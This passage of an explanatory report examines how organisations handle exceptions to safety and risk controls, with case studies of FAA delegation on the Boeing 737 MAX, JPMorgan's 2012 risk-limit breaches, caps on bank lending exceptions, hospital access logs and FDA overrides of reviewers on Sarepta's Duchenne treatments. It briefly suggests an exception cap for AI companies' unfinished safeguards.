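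The FAA meant to delegate low-risk work and keep the critical or novel parts of a design for itself. For the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the design, it had delegated 79 of 91. Unions representing FAA staff warned in February 2017 that it "contradicts human nature" to expect a company with so much money at stake to always judge its own compliance correctly. The unions had an interest, since delegation takes work from their members, but events soon gave their warning more weight.

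### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. New software called MCAS played a central part in both crashes. It could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and it relied on a single sensor.

Boeing's certifiers knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not. In 2013 one of them approved a plan to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because Boeing feared that calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 another certifier asked whether pilots could cope if the software activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Several certifiers also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation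 in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". None of them told the FAA about the repeated-activation question or the simulator result, and no rule specifically required them to.

Boeing disputes part of this account. Its lawyer wrote to the committee that staff at the 2013 meeting had agreed to keep calling the software MCAS. The committee answered that, according to the same record of the meeting, staff would use that name internally but describe the software differently to outsiders. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. That may be true, but it would mean the regulations were seriously flawed.

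These examples could all have happened without a manager threatening anyone. The certifiers raised some concerns with colleagues and dropped them after a reassuring answer. They could refuse to sign for something that broke a rule, but had no grounds to refuse when a test result was worrying but broke no rule. They needed a separate duty to report such results to the FAA, and an easy way to do so.

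Even then, the FAA might not have acted. In two other disputes, over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning, senior FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists in Boeing's favour, according to the committee. In an FAA survey, an employee complained that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Moving the final decision outside the company does not prevent an override if the company can appeal informally to a more sympathetic official.

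### Pressure on the certifiers

The best figures on pressure come from Boeing's own survey of its certifiers in November 2016, when work on certifying the MAX was at its height. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the more than 520 certifiers who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Four-fifths of those who perceived pressure had encountered it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both a certifier and one of Boeing's technical experts.

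These figures measure perceptions, and they could be biased either way, because certifiers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer and those who feared the consequences less likely. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, told the committee that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. But knowing how to report it is little help to someone who expects to suffer for doing so. Boeing's chief engineer said that the company trained managers in how to treat certifiers, and that the FAA had audited its response. Two former leaders of the MAX programme knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

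Employees without the authority to certify aircraft had even less power. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, e-mailed its general manager, Scott Campbell, that exhausted employees were bypassing established processes. He asked Campbell to halt the production line temporarily. Campbell replied that quality came before schedule. Pierson testified that when they met five weeks later, he told Campbell the military would stop in such circumstances, and Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production. Muilenburg said the company later added quality checks in response to Pierson's concerns, but acknowledged that it had not changed the production rate. The committee found no evidence that the factory problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash.

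The FAA had already tried to protect the certifiers' independence. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in its certification unit would not advocate for the company. It also paid $12 million, about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profit it made during the years when most of the violations occurred. In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed two more penalties totalling $1.25 million, alleging that managers in South Carolina had unduly pressured certifiers or interfered with their work. The larger penalty concerned how Boeing had organised the unit. Boeing replied that it would not tolerate such pressure, which it called "inconsistent with our values", according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure on Safety Oversight* (2020).

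### The reforms of 2020 and a disputed signature

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which banned interference with the certifiers' work and protected their right to communicate directly with the FAA. The ban was meant to deter managers from pressuring certifiers, and direct contact let certifiers raise concerns with the FAA that colleagues had explained away.

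The Act also ordered an outside review of how well such arrangements worked. The expert panel examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drew on over 250 interviews. Its findings appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. Boeing had by then reorganised the management of its certifiers. The panel found that this reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, and that Boeing communicated the certifiers' independence effectively.

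But Boeing could still retaliate against certifiers through their salaries and through the rankings it used to decide whom to put on unpaid leave. The panel concluded that this affected their ability to do their work. Such retaliation is hard to prove, because a manager can give another reason for a small pay rise. Certifiers also doubted that Boeing's safety reporting systems would protect them. A certifier's career still depends on Boeing.

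In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The agency said it was working through them with Boeing and tracking each one.

A year later the FAA (2025) announced a case that closely fits the panel's concerns. It found that a Boeing employee from outside the certification unit had pressed a certifier to sign off on a 737 MAX so the company could meet its delivery schedule. The certifier had already determined the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards. The FAA did not say in its announcement whether the certifier signed.

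This was an attempt at an informal override. Separation of duties apparently prevented the employee from approving the aircraft without the certifier, so the employee tried to change the certifier's mind. But it also made one person the obvious target for pressure from everyone worried about the schedule. A formal procedure would have required the employee to put the objection in writing and send it to someone outside the delivery team.

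The FAA proposed fines totalling $3,139,319 for this and hundreds of other violations between September 2023 and February 2024, and said it had used its maximum authority under the law. Boeing had 30 days to respond after receiving the penalty letters. The company said it was reviewing the proposal and pointed to a safety and quality plan it had introduced under FAA oversight in 2024, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

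The FAA had already used a stronger tool than fines, a limit on production. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Boeing workers had removed four bolts during a repair and not put them back. They had not recorded the removal, and nobody had inspected the work before the aircraft left the factory. Within three weeks the FAA effectively limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, and it later said it would not lift the limit until it was satisfied with Boeing's corrective plan. The fines were fixed and fairly small, but a production limit costs Boeing more the longer the problems last, so even managers who care only about deliveries have a reason to fix them.

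### What the law asks of Boeing's directors

Boeing's directors could have demanded safety information before either crash. Shareholders alleged in a Delaware lawsuit that the board had no safety committee at the time and received no regular safety reports, so the directors depended on what managers chose to tell them.

The suit was *derivative*, meaning that shareholders sue on the company's behalf and the company receives any money they win. Shareholders normally have to ask the board to sue first, but a court excuses them if the directors could not consider the request impartially, for example because most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability.

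The shareholders relied on the *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 case, under which directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Directors can breach it by failing to set up any system for reporting problems, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. A breach requires bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job, so even gross negligence is not enough. The court called such claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win a judgment, according to Mondaq (2021).

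In September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, nevertheless let the main claims against the directors proceed, while dismissing those against Boeing's officers (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). Zurn concluded that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach by claiming that the directors had set up no way of overseeing safety before the first crash and had ignored warning signs between the two crashes, according to The D&O Diary (2021). Zurn ruled only on whether the allegations were strong enough to proceed, and no trial tested them. The directors replied in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the court had only a partial record and that they were confident about what the full one would show.

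The parties settled that November for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing. The company also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety and to have at least three directors with relevant expertise. It separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair, and a new safety organisation would report to both the chief engineer and the committee. These changes gave directors a source of safety information besides the chief executive.

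After the door panel blew off, shareholders sued again, and the same judge dismissed the case in August 2026. Zurn (2026) recounted in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that the directors now discussed safety at every board meeting and that the new committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings from reports the board had received. Zurn objected that relying on these warnings would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. The objection is strong, because directors who could be sued over every warning they received would have a reason to ask for fewer.

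The ruling also shows how little the duty requires once a reporting system exists. Boeing's directors had heard for years that employees were incorrectly marking manufacturing steps as complete. They learned from a 2023 report that the company's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn found no bad faith, since management was working on the problem and had not told the directors that they needed to act. Production targets were business decisions, which courts generally leave to directors. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that the board had agreed to slow production to protect quality and safety.

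The directors had also received reports about interference with certifiers, including a 2022 survey. Zurn did not treat these reports as a warning of the blowout, because the shareholders had not connected the interference to the missing bolts. That is reasonable in a lawsuit about one accident, but pressure on certifiers can weaken many checks without causing an accident that anyone can trace to it. Directors could go further than the law requires and ask how often certifiers had refused to approve an aircraft, and whether those who refused later did worse than their colleagues in pay and furlough rankings.

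## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss and the logging of risk limit breaches

Large banks already keep the kind of count that Boeing's directors could have asked for. When a trading desk takes more risk than its limits allow, the bank records the breach and notifies managers. At JPMorgan Chase, one office breached its limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Executives and the bank's main regulator received reports of the breaches, yet the office kept adding to its positions until late March. It eventually lost about $6 billion on them.

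The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in March 2013. It draws on the bank's emails, recorded phone calls, and interviews with executives and regulators. The London traders most closely involved declined to speak to the investigators, so the report takes their explanations from notes of what they told JPMorgan's internal inquiry.

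### How a risk limit works

A *risk limit* is a ceiling on some measure of how much a trading desk could lose. It resembles a release gate that the desk has to pass every day. One common measure is *value at risk*, an estimate of the loss that a desk is not expected to exceed on, say, 95 days out of 100.

Suppose an analyst is calculating this figure for a trading desk. She takes the price changes from each of the last 200 trading days and works out what the desk's current holdings would have gained or lost on each. On the ten worst days, 5% of the total, the holdings would have lost more than $20 million. The desk's value at risk is therefore $20 million, within its limit of $25 million.

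If the desk doubles its holdings, every gain and loss doubles too. Its value at risk rises to $40 million, which breaches the limit. The desk can sell some holdings, a manager can raise the limit, or the analyst can change the calculation. If she uses price changes from a calmer period, the figure might fall back to $20 million, even though the desk's holdings haven't changed and it could lose just as much.

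Value at risk also doesn't measure how large the losses on the ten worst days could be. The figure would be the same whether the largest loss was $45 million or $450 million, so banks set several kinds of limit at once.

### The breaches at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, about $350 billion. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. JPMorgan described the portfolio as a hedge against losses elsewhere in the bank, but the Senate investigators found little documentation of what it was hedging. The portfolio's net size roughly tripled in the first three months of 2012, to $157 billion. Other traders nicknamed the man placing the trades "the London Whale".

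By mid-January the trades had helped push the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, agreed by email to raise the limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Dimon replied, "I approve." According to the request, the Chief Investment Office would soon have a new model that produced a lower value-at-risk figure.

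This was close to how an exception should be logged, with named deciders, a reason and an expiry date. But the breach ended because the bank changed the calculation, not because the Chief Investment Office reduced its risk. When the new model came into use in late January, the office's value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. Staff thought the old model overstated the risk, which was a defensible reason for wanting a new one. However, an analyst in the office had developed the replacement, and the bank adopted it just as the old model was constraining the traders. The new model relied on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. JPMorgan found errors in it and went back to the old model in May.

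The bank did even less about some other limits. One capped how much the portfolio's value could change if the price of insurance against company defaults moved slightly. The portfolio was at twice that limit in January and more than ten times over it by mid-April. Risk managers considered the measure outdated and planned to replace it, but in the meantime they neither enforced the limit nor formally suspended it.

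Another measure estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad conditions. In early 2012 the estimate was $6.3 billion, which the office's head of market risk dismissed as "garbage". The portfolio eventually lost about $6.2 billion. The close match is partly luck, since the measure was not a forecast, but it correctly showed that the portfolio could lose billions.

The Senate investigators counted six breaches in the second half of 2011, about 170 in the first quarter of 2012 and about 160 in April. The head of the Chief Investment Office had ordered the traders to stop trading on 23 March, so responding to the April breaches could not have prevented much of the loss. By then the positions were so large that the bank could not sell them quickly without moving prices against itself.

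The traders also had some influence over how large their losses appeared, because they estimated the value of their own positions. A loss limit does little to constrain traders who can choose favourable prices as they approach it. JPMorgan later reduced its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million after concluding that it could not trust the traders' estimates.

Dimon called the press coverage "a complete tempest in a teapot" in April and later acknowledged he had been wrong. JPMorgan said it had made mistakes but that its senior managers had acted in good faith and never meant to mislead anyone. Its directors halved Dimon's pay for 2012.

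### Why the log stopped nothing

Many entries in JPMorgan's log recorded a breach but no decision. Dimon and Hogan did make a decision about the January breach, but for months nobody gave a reason for letting the portfolio stay over the limit on default insurance, or a deadline for bringing it back under. A log like this can help investigators afterwards, but it can restrain people at the time only if someone has to act on each entry.

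The rules also treated the hundredth breach much like the first. Each breach produced a notice with an explanation, which managers could accept. Some of those explanations were reasonable on their own, because no single risk measure is very reliable. But several different measures indicated the same problem, and no rule required the traders to stop after a certain number of breaches.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency that supervises national banks, had the same information because it received JPMorgan's routine reports of breaches. According to the Senate report, the OCC failed to investigate them before newspapers wrote about the trades in April. Notifying an outsider is much less useful if the outsider also treats the reports as routine.

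### Exceptions that run out

American rules on property lending handle exceptions differently. The OCC's *Real Estate Lending Standards* (2023) contains guidelines that several banking regulators share. These limit the *loan-to-value ratio*, the size of a loan as a percentage of the value of the property securing it. For example, the limit is 65% for undeveloped land and 85% for a completed commercial building. If the borrower stops paying, the bank can sell the property, and the gap between the loan and the property's value protects the bank against a fall in prices.

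A bank may lend more than the limit to a borrower who is a good risk for other reasons. The Federal Reserve mentions credit score or debt-to-income ratio as possible grounds. The bank should put a written justification in the permanent loan file, identify every such loan in its records, and report the total to its board at least quarterly. The directors set the standards for approving exceptions and should hear about large ones individually.

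This is a more thorough version of JPMorgan's log, but it also caps the total. Together, the loans over the limits should not exceed 100% of the bank's total capital, roughly the cushion that absorbs its losses. Within that total, loans on property other than one-to-four-family homes, such as commercial property, farms and blocks of flats, should not exceed 30% of capital.

An invented bank has $200 million of capital and can hold up to $200 million in exceptions, of which at most $60 million can be commercial. It already has $52 million of commercial exceptions when a developer asks to borrow $10.8 million against a finished row of shops worth $12 million. The loan would be 90% of the shops' value, above the limit of 85%, or $10.2 million.

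The loan is only $600,000 too large, but the whole $10.8 million counts towards the cap. It would take the bank's commercial exceptions to $62.8 million, $2.8 million over the cap. Even if the loan officer has an excellent written justification and the directors agree with it, the bank has no room for the loan. If the developer put in another $600,000, the loan would no longer need an exception. Otherwise, the bank could wait until another borrower had repaid enough to come back within the limits, and then remove that loan from the total.

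Because the cap limits exceptions, an exception for the shops uses up room that other loan officers at this bank might want for their own customers. That gives them a reason to object to a weak case. Under JPMorgan's rules, a trader's request for more room took nothing away from anyone else. The directors at this bank also learn how close it is to the cap before it gets there.

The cap is less strict than the arithmetic suggests. The guidelines say that banks "should" stay below it, and regulators supervise a bank more closely as it approaches the cap. The OCC's *Federal Regulators Advise Banks and Thrifts About Risks* (1999) reminded lenders that guidelines from 1992 also applied to home loans with high loan-to-value ratios. Several kinds of loan do not count toward the cap, including some that a government guarantees and some that a bank renews without lending new money. The exemption for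 renewals helps a bank work with a struggling borrower, but it could also keep a bad loan out of the total.

A bank could also evade the cap by changing how it measures the loans, much as JPMorgan's new model lowered its value at risk. If an appraiser valued the shops at $12.8 million, the same loan would be within the limit. To guard against this, the OCC requires that an outside appraiser have no financial or other interest in the property or the transaction. JPMorgan had no comparable separation when its Chief Investment Office developed its own risk model.

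Regulators sometimes need to change the calculation too. The cap was based on total capital, which some small banks no longer have to calculate. The FDIC's *Real Estate Lending Standards* (2021), a rule from the agency that insures bank deposits, introduced a substitute meant to give roughly the same results. The agency published the change and its reasons, and it had no loans of its own waiting for approval.

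Despite these guidelines, hundreds of American banks failed after the 2008 financial crisis, many of them because of property loans. A cap on exceptions restricts only the loans that break the limits. A bank can still make too many loans within the limits, and a fall in property prices can wipe out the margin on all of them.

An AI company could adopt a similar rule, for example by allowing no more than three unfinished safeguards across all its released models. A team that wanted a fourth exception would have to wait until another team finished one of its safeguards. The company would have to weight the exceptions, because it can't add them up in dollars as banks can, and one missing safeguard against biological weapons may be more dangerous than ten minor omissions. The people who want the release should not choose the weights.

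### When exceptions become routine

Some organisations cannot cap exceptions safely. A hospital that let doctors open only 50 restricted records a month in emergencies could endanger patients who needed care after the limit was reached. Hospitals tend to allow the access, record it and rely on someone checking later.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic record system. Staff normally had access according to their roles, but they could use an exception mechanism to reach other records when their work required it. Rostad and Edsberg found that staff used the mechanism too often, and too widely across the hospital, for its use to be considered exceptional.

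Most of the staff may not have been prying. Patients move between wards and colleagues cover for each other, so a nurse may often need a record that her official role does not include. But thousands of legitimate uses in a log make it hard to spot someone who is merely curious about a neighbour's illness.

Checking everything afterwards may be impractical. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian student thesis, simulated two scenarios in a fictional system. It concluded that a large hospital could not feasibly audit every entry, and that auditing even a few per cent would be a very large job. A hospital could check a small random sample, as auditors do with transactions, but would miss most individual cases of misuse. The thesis favours basing access on decisions about a patient's care. If a doctor orders a scan, the staff who carry it out could see the record without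 needing an exception. This would leave fewer exceptions to check, though a simulation is weak evidence of how well it would work in a real hospital.

The OCC's guidelines say that too many exceptions may signal weaker lending practices or "may suggest a need to revise the loan policy". The CBUAE's rules on risk models also treat frequent exceptions as a possible sign of a faulty rule. A bank can test a limit in its loan policy by comparing default rates. If its exception loans default no more often than its other loans over several years, including a bad year for property, the limit is probably too strict.

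Comparisons like this are much harder when the harm is rare. Many exceptions in a row can then pass safely even if the limit is right, and each safe one seems to support the next.

### Whether independent risk officers reduce losses

If a log is useful only when someone acts on it, that person's independence should matter. Banks have a *chief risk officer*, who leads the staff responsible for measuring risks and challenging the people who take them. Researchers have compared banks with more and less powerful risk officers.

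Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at the 74 largest listed bank holding companies in the United States. They collected the data by hand, including whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Companies that scored highly in 2006, before the financial crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008.

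The 2013 *Journal of Finance* version, also called *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, covers 1995 to 2010. It finds that companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower *tail risk*, the danger of very large losses, in the next. They also earned a higher return on assets. Companies that had scored well before the crisis had fewer borrowers in serious arrears and better share returns during it. These results count against the idea that strong risk officers make a bank safer only by making it less profitable.

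Ellul and Yerramilli do not establish that the risk officers caused the difference. A cautious bank might pay its risk officer well and also avoid dangerous loans. They partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any caution that stays constant. They also adjusted for the chief executive's financial incentives, and for the possibility that past risk had led a bank to change its controls. However, a new chief executive who wanted less risk could strengthen the risk staff and sell risky assets in the same year, and the method might then wrongly attribute the effect of the sales to the stronger risk staff.

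In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid looked more directly at whom the chief risk officer reports to. Banks whose officer reported to the board had better share returns and returns on equity in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else, though mostly this meant smaller losses. More conventional signs of good governance usually made no difference or were associated with worse results.

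This fits the case for a separate reporting line, since an officer who reports to the chief executive may have to challenge the person who sets their pay. But the study covers only one crisis, and it has the same problem of cause and effect because banks chose their own reporting lines. It also measures outcomes for shareholders, and an AI company's shareholders could profit from a release that harmed other people.

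Later research suggests that creating a new body is not enough to reduce risk. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that setting up a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that such a committee can still be valuable, because helping a bank take a sensible amount of risk might mean recommending more as well as less. Many large, complex banks had risk committees before a 2010 law required them, so it is also unlikely that the committees alone separated the safe banks from the dangerous ones.

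What the directors do may matter more. *Risk governance*, another study of American bank holding companies, examined boards that adopted "risk appetite" practices, deciding in advance how much risk the company was willing to take. Those companies performed significantly better on headline measures. Regulators had pressed banks to meet higher standards, so adoption was not entirely voluntary, but well-run banks may still have complied sooner.

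JPMorgan had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee in 2012. Hogan, the chief risk officer, had been in the post for only a few weeks when he and Dimon raised the limit. The Chief Investment Office had its own chief risk officer, who started that January and had never worked in risk management. A researcher who only counted job titles would have recorded both officers' posts as filled. Ellul and Yerramilli also look at an officer's pay and rank, which is a better test, but these would not show whether the officer had ever made a trader sell anything.

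## Written overrides of drug reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration

Senior officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who overruled the scientists reviewing a drug have signed memoranda giving their reasons, and the agency has published them. These are some of the best-documented formal overrides in any field. At JPMorgan, by contrast, staff could log a breach without anyone having to explain why the trading should continue.

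The most disputed examples concern two treatments made by Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that mainly affects boys. Patients lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting. They lose the ability to walk, and most die young of heart or breathing failure.

### How reviewers can appeal

When a company applies to sell a drug, FDA doctors, statisticians and pharmacologists assess the company's data in written reviews. Their division makes a recommendation, and the head of the office above it normally signs the decision. That office belongs to one of the FDA's centres, whose director can reach a different conclusion.

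*Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) explains how staff can object to a decision. They send a written statement to the manager one level above whoever made the decision, and that manager must answer in writing. They can then appeal further, up to the centre director, who may appoint a panel in serious cases. After that, a board chaired by the FDA's chief scientist examines whether the centre heard the objector and considered all the evidence. The commissioner, who runs the FDA, decides whether the centre must reconsider the matter.

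The FDA has a well-developed system of formal dissent. Its designers assumed that the centre director would judge disputes between other people, but in 2016 the director was a party to one.

### Eteplirsen and the 0.3% effect

Eteplirsen helps muscle cells skip a faulty part of the dystrophin gene and make a shortened version of the protein. The drug could suit about 13% of Duchenne patients. Sarepta's main trial had only 12 boys and did not show that eteplirsen helped them walk further.

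The company could still seek *accelerated approval*, which the FDA can grant to a drug for a serious disease based on a *surrogate endpoint*, a laboratory measurement used in place of a direct measure of benefit to patients. The drug's effect on that measurement must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, a phrase that no regulation defines. The company must then confirm the benefit in another trial.

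Two ways of measuring dystrophin gave very different results. After 180 weeks of treatment, Sarepta found the protein in 17.4% of muscle fibres, compared with 1.1% in untreated samples. But this test counts a fibre as positive however little dystrophin it contains. A test of the total amount of dystrophin found an average of 0.93% of the normal level.

Most of these boys had no usable muscle sample from before treatment, so the FDA asked for paired samples from another trial. After 48 weeks, dystrophin in 12 patients had risen by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level. The range reflects different ways of handling readings too small to measure. Only one patient's level rose by more than 1% of normal.

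Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the decision, accepted that the rise was real but thought it was far too small to help. He believed patients would need about 10% of the normal level, and compared the effect to removing 1/32 of an inch from 10 inches of snow. The review team unanimously recommended refusal. A panel of outside advisers had also voted 7–6 against accelerated approval, but this was before Sarepta submitted the paired samples.

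Janet Woodcock, the centre director, overruled the reviewers in a memorandum she signed on 14 July 2016. She argued that the 10% figure came largely from older tests that overestimated low levels of dystrophin, and that nobody had established the minimum level needed to help patients. She pointed out that boys with certain mutations keep walking about two years longer than other patients, possibly because their muscles naturally make traces of the protein. Even six more months of walking, she argued, would matter to a family. She called her decision "the greatest flexibility possible for FDA while remaining within its statutory framework".

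Woodcock made a good case against the 10% threshold, but the lack of a known minimum is not evidence that 0.3% is enough. The researchers who studied the boys with milder mutations had only suggested that traces of dystrophin might explain the difference. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, agreed with Unger on the science.

### An appeal that nobody decided on the science

Unger appealed four days after Woodcock signed. They had agreed to skip the panel stage, since Woodcock had already made up her mind and a panel could have added 50 working days.

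Borio's board found that Unger had had an adequate chance to argue his case, as he acknowledged. But it was troubled that Woodcock had told the reviewers on 4 May that she intended to approve the drug, before she had seen even their draft reviews. When she later circulated her own draft, most of them saw no point in challenging it. The board also noted that no one had formally reviewed Unger's scientific arguments. If anyone had reviewed their substance at all, it was Woodcock, who "resolved the conflict in her own favor". The board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or appoint experts to do so.

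Califf deferred to Woodcock. He wrote that he had no more technical expertise than the people already involved, according to Citeline's *Exondys Approval* (Exondys is the drug's brand name). He later explained that he did not think a political appointee should get involved in decisions about individual products (BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016)). Both are good reasons not to settle a scientific question alone, but the board had offered him the panel of experts as an alternative.

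The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September 2016 and published Califf's memorandum the same day. Its public file on the drug also includes Unger's appeal, Woodcock's reasons and the board's criticisms.

### Elevidys and the trial that missed its target

In June 2023 Peter Marks, the director of the FDA centre that handles vaccines and gene therapies, granted accelerated approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. The approval covered four- and five-year-olds who could walk. According to Citeline's *Sarepta's Elevidys*, the clinical, statistical and pharmacology reviewers had all recommended refusal. FDAnews' *CBER Director Says Muscular Dystrophy Gene Therapy Deserved Accelerated Approval* reported that outside advisers had voted 8–6 in favour. Marks's memorandum on the decision became public the day after the approval.

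A larger trial then compared Elevidys with a placebo in 125 boys aged four to seven. Its main outcome was a 34-point scale of standing, walking and similar movements. Marks, in *Center Director Decisional Memo*, gives these results after a year:

| Outcome | Treated boys compared with placebo group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Movement scale (main outcome) | 0.65 points better | 0.2441 |
| Rising from the floor | 0.64 seconds faster | 0.0025 |
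| Walking or running 10 metres | 0.42 seconds faster | 0.0048 |
| Climbing four stairs | 0.36 seconds faster | 0.0412 |
| Walking or running 100 metres | 3.29 seconds faster | 0.1942 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment did nothing. For the main outcome it was about 24%, far above the usual limit of 5%, so the trial failed.

In June 2024 Marks overruled his staff again. He gave Elevidys full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. He acknowledged the failed result but found the timed tests "compelling". He noted that the FDA had approved other Duchenne drugs based on tests of rising from the floor or climbing stairs. He also argued that a child who gains a little muscle function may keep the ability to climb stairs or walk independently.

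Relying on the other outcomes after the main one has failed is risky, because the more outcomes researchers measure, the more likely one is to look good by luck. A rough correction divides the 5% limit by the number of outcomes. With seven outcomes, the limit would be about 0.7%, and the results for rising and for 10 metres would still pass, so Marks was relying on more than a single lucky result. But on the main scale, the six- and seven-year-olds gained only 0.06 points more than the placebo group, which is weak support for extending the approval to older children.

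Marks's case for patients who could not walk was weaker still. The placebo trial had included none of them. Sarepta had treated eight in another study, and he compared arm movement in six of them with records of 54 untreated patients. He acknowledged that safety data for this group were limited.

In the first half of 2025, two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company at first refused, then agreed. Later that month the FDA let it resume supplying patients who could walk. In November the agency limited the approval to those patients and added its most prominent type of warning, about liver injury and liver failure. Fidler (2026) reported in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* that by July 2026 Elevidys sales were declining and Sarepta had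 appointed a new chief executive.

Marks agreed with the reviewers about the treatment's safety and disagreed with them about whether it worked, so the deaths do not show that the reviewers foresaw this danger. But a risk of death is much harder to justify when the benefit is unproven. A controlled trial in patients who could not walk was already under way in 2024, and Marks could have waited for it.

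### When overriding reviewers can be right

Woodcock gave the best general argument for overriding reviewers when she spoke to the eteplirsen advisers. Regulators work hard to avoid approving ineffective drugs, she said, but often give little thought to the opposite mistake of refusing effective ones. Patients suffer most of the harm from that second mistake and have little say in the standard for approval. A boy who is losing the ability to walk may lose it for good before a better trial finishes.

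Congress also intended accelerated approval to allow more uncertainty than ordinary approval. If reviewers demand near-certainty, they effectively abolish the accelerated pathway. How much uncertainty to accept is partly a question of values, and a centre director is a reasonable person to decide it because they oversee drugs for many diseases and are responsible for the whole policy.

The reviewers can also be wrong about the science. Miceli and Nelson, two Duchenne researchers, and 33 other experts supported accelerated approval of eteplirsen. They wrote that the FDA's briefing documents on the drug contained "scientifically questionable" comparisons and errors.

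Patients might still have received eteplirsen if the FDA had refused to approve it. Unger suggested that Sarepta supply the drug at cost while it tested higher doses, which might have produced far more dystrophin. He feared that approval would give families false hope, expose boys to infections from the catheters used for weekly infusions, and make it harder to recruit patients for trials of better drugs.

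### Pressure and late trials

Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval, some abusive. At Woodcock's direction, the reviewers met patient groups between six and twelve times, and one reviewer described the meetings as "intimidating". The FDA must by law consider patients' views. Patients know better than anyone what a small improvement is worth, but they are less able to judge whether a drug caused it.

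Woodcock also told the appeal board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and might not be able to afford further research without an approval. This concern had some merit, because a bankrupt company cannot develop new drugs, but a company's finances are not evidence that its current drug works. Sarepta had complained directly to Woodcock about the reviewers' requests, according to Citeline's *Sarepta Complained To Woodcock About Exondys 51 Review Early And Often*. BioPharma Dive reported that Califf examined her conduct and concluded that she had not given in to pressure from patients, the public or the press.

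Confirmatory trials are supposed to correct mistaken accelerated approvals, but a company has less reason to hurry its trial once it is selling the drug. Nearly eight years after the FDA approved eteplirsen, Marks noted that companies had not yet completed confirmatory trials for three of the four drugs of eteplirsen's type. The trial of the fourth, viltolarsen, had found no statistically significant improvement in the time patients took to stand up.

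Califf had warned that the "serious shortcomings" of eteplirsen's development should not set a broad precedent, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News. Sarepta nevertheless won approval for a similar drug, golodirsen, using the same surrogate endpoint, after the FDA had first turned it down. Unger again objected. Peter Stein, the official who granted Sarepta's appeal, noted that the company had not carried out the eteplirsen trial on time (Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*).

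### What the written record achieved

Having to sign a memorandum did not stop Woodcock or Marks from overriding their reviewers. But the memoranda show who approved these treatments, whereas Meta's staff had to guess what "Mark decision" meant. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed both Elevidys approvals, could quote the FDA's own clinical review, in which the reviewers wrote that Marks was approving the treatment "by overriding" them. Anyone can also compare Marks's interpretation of the timed tests with the result he set aside.

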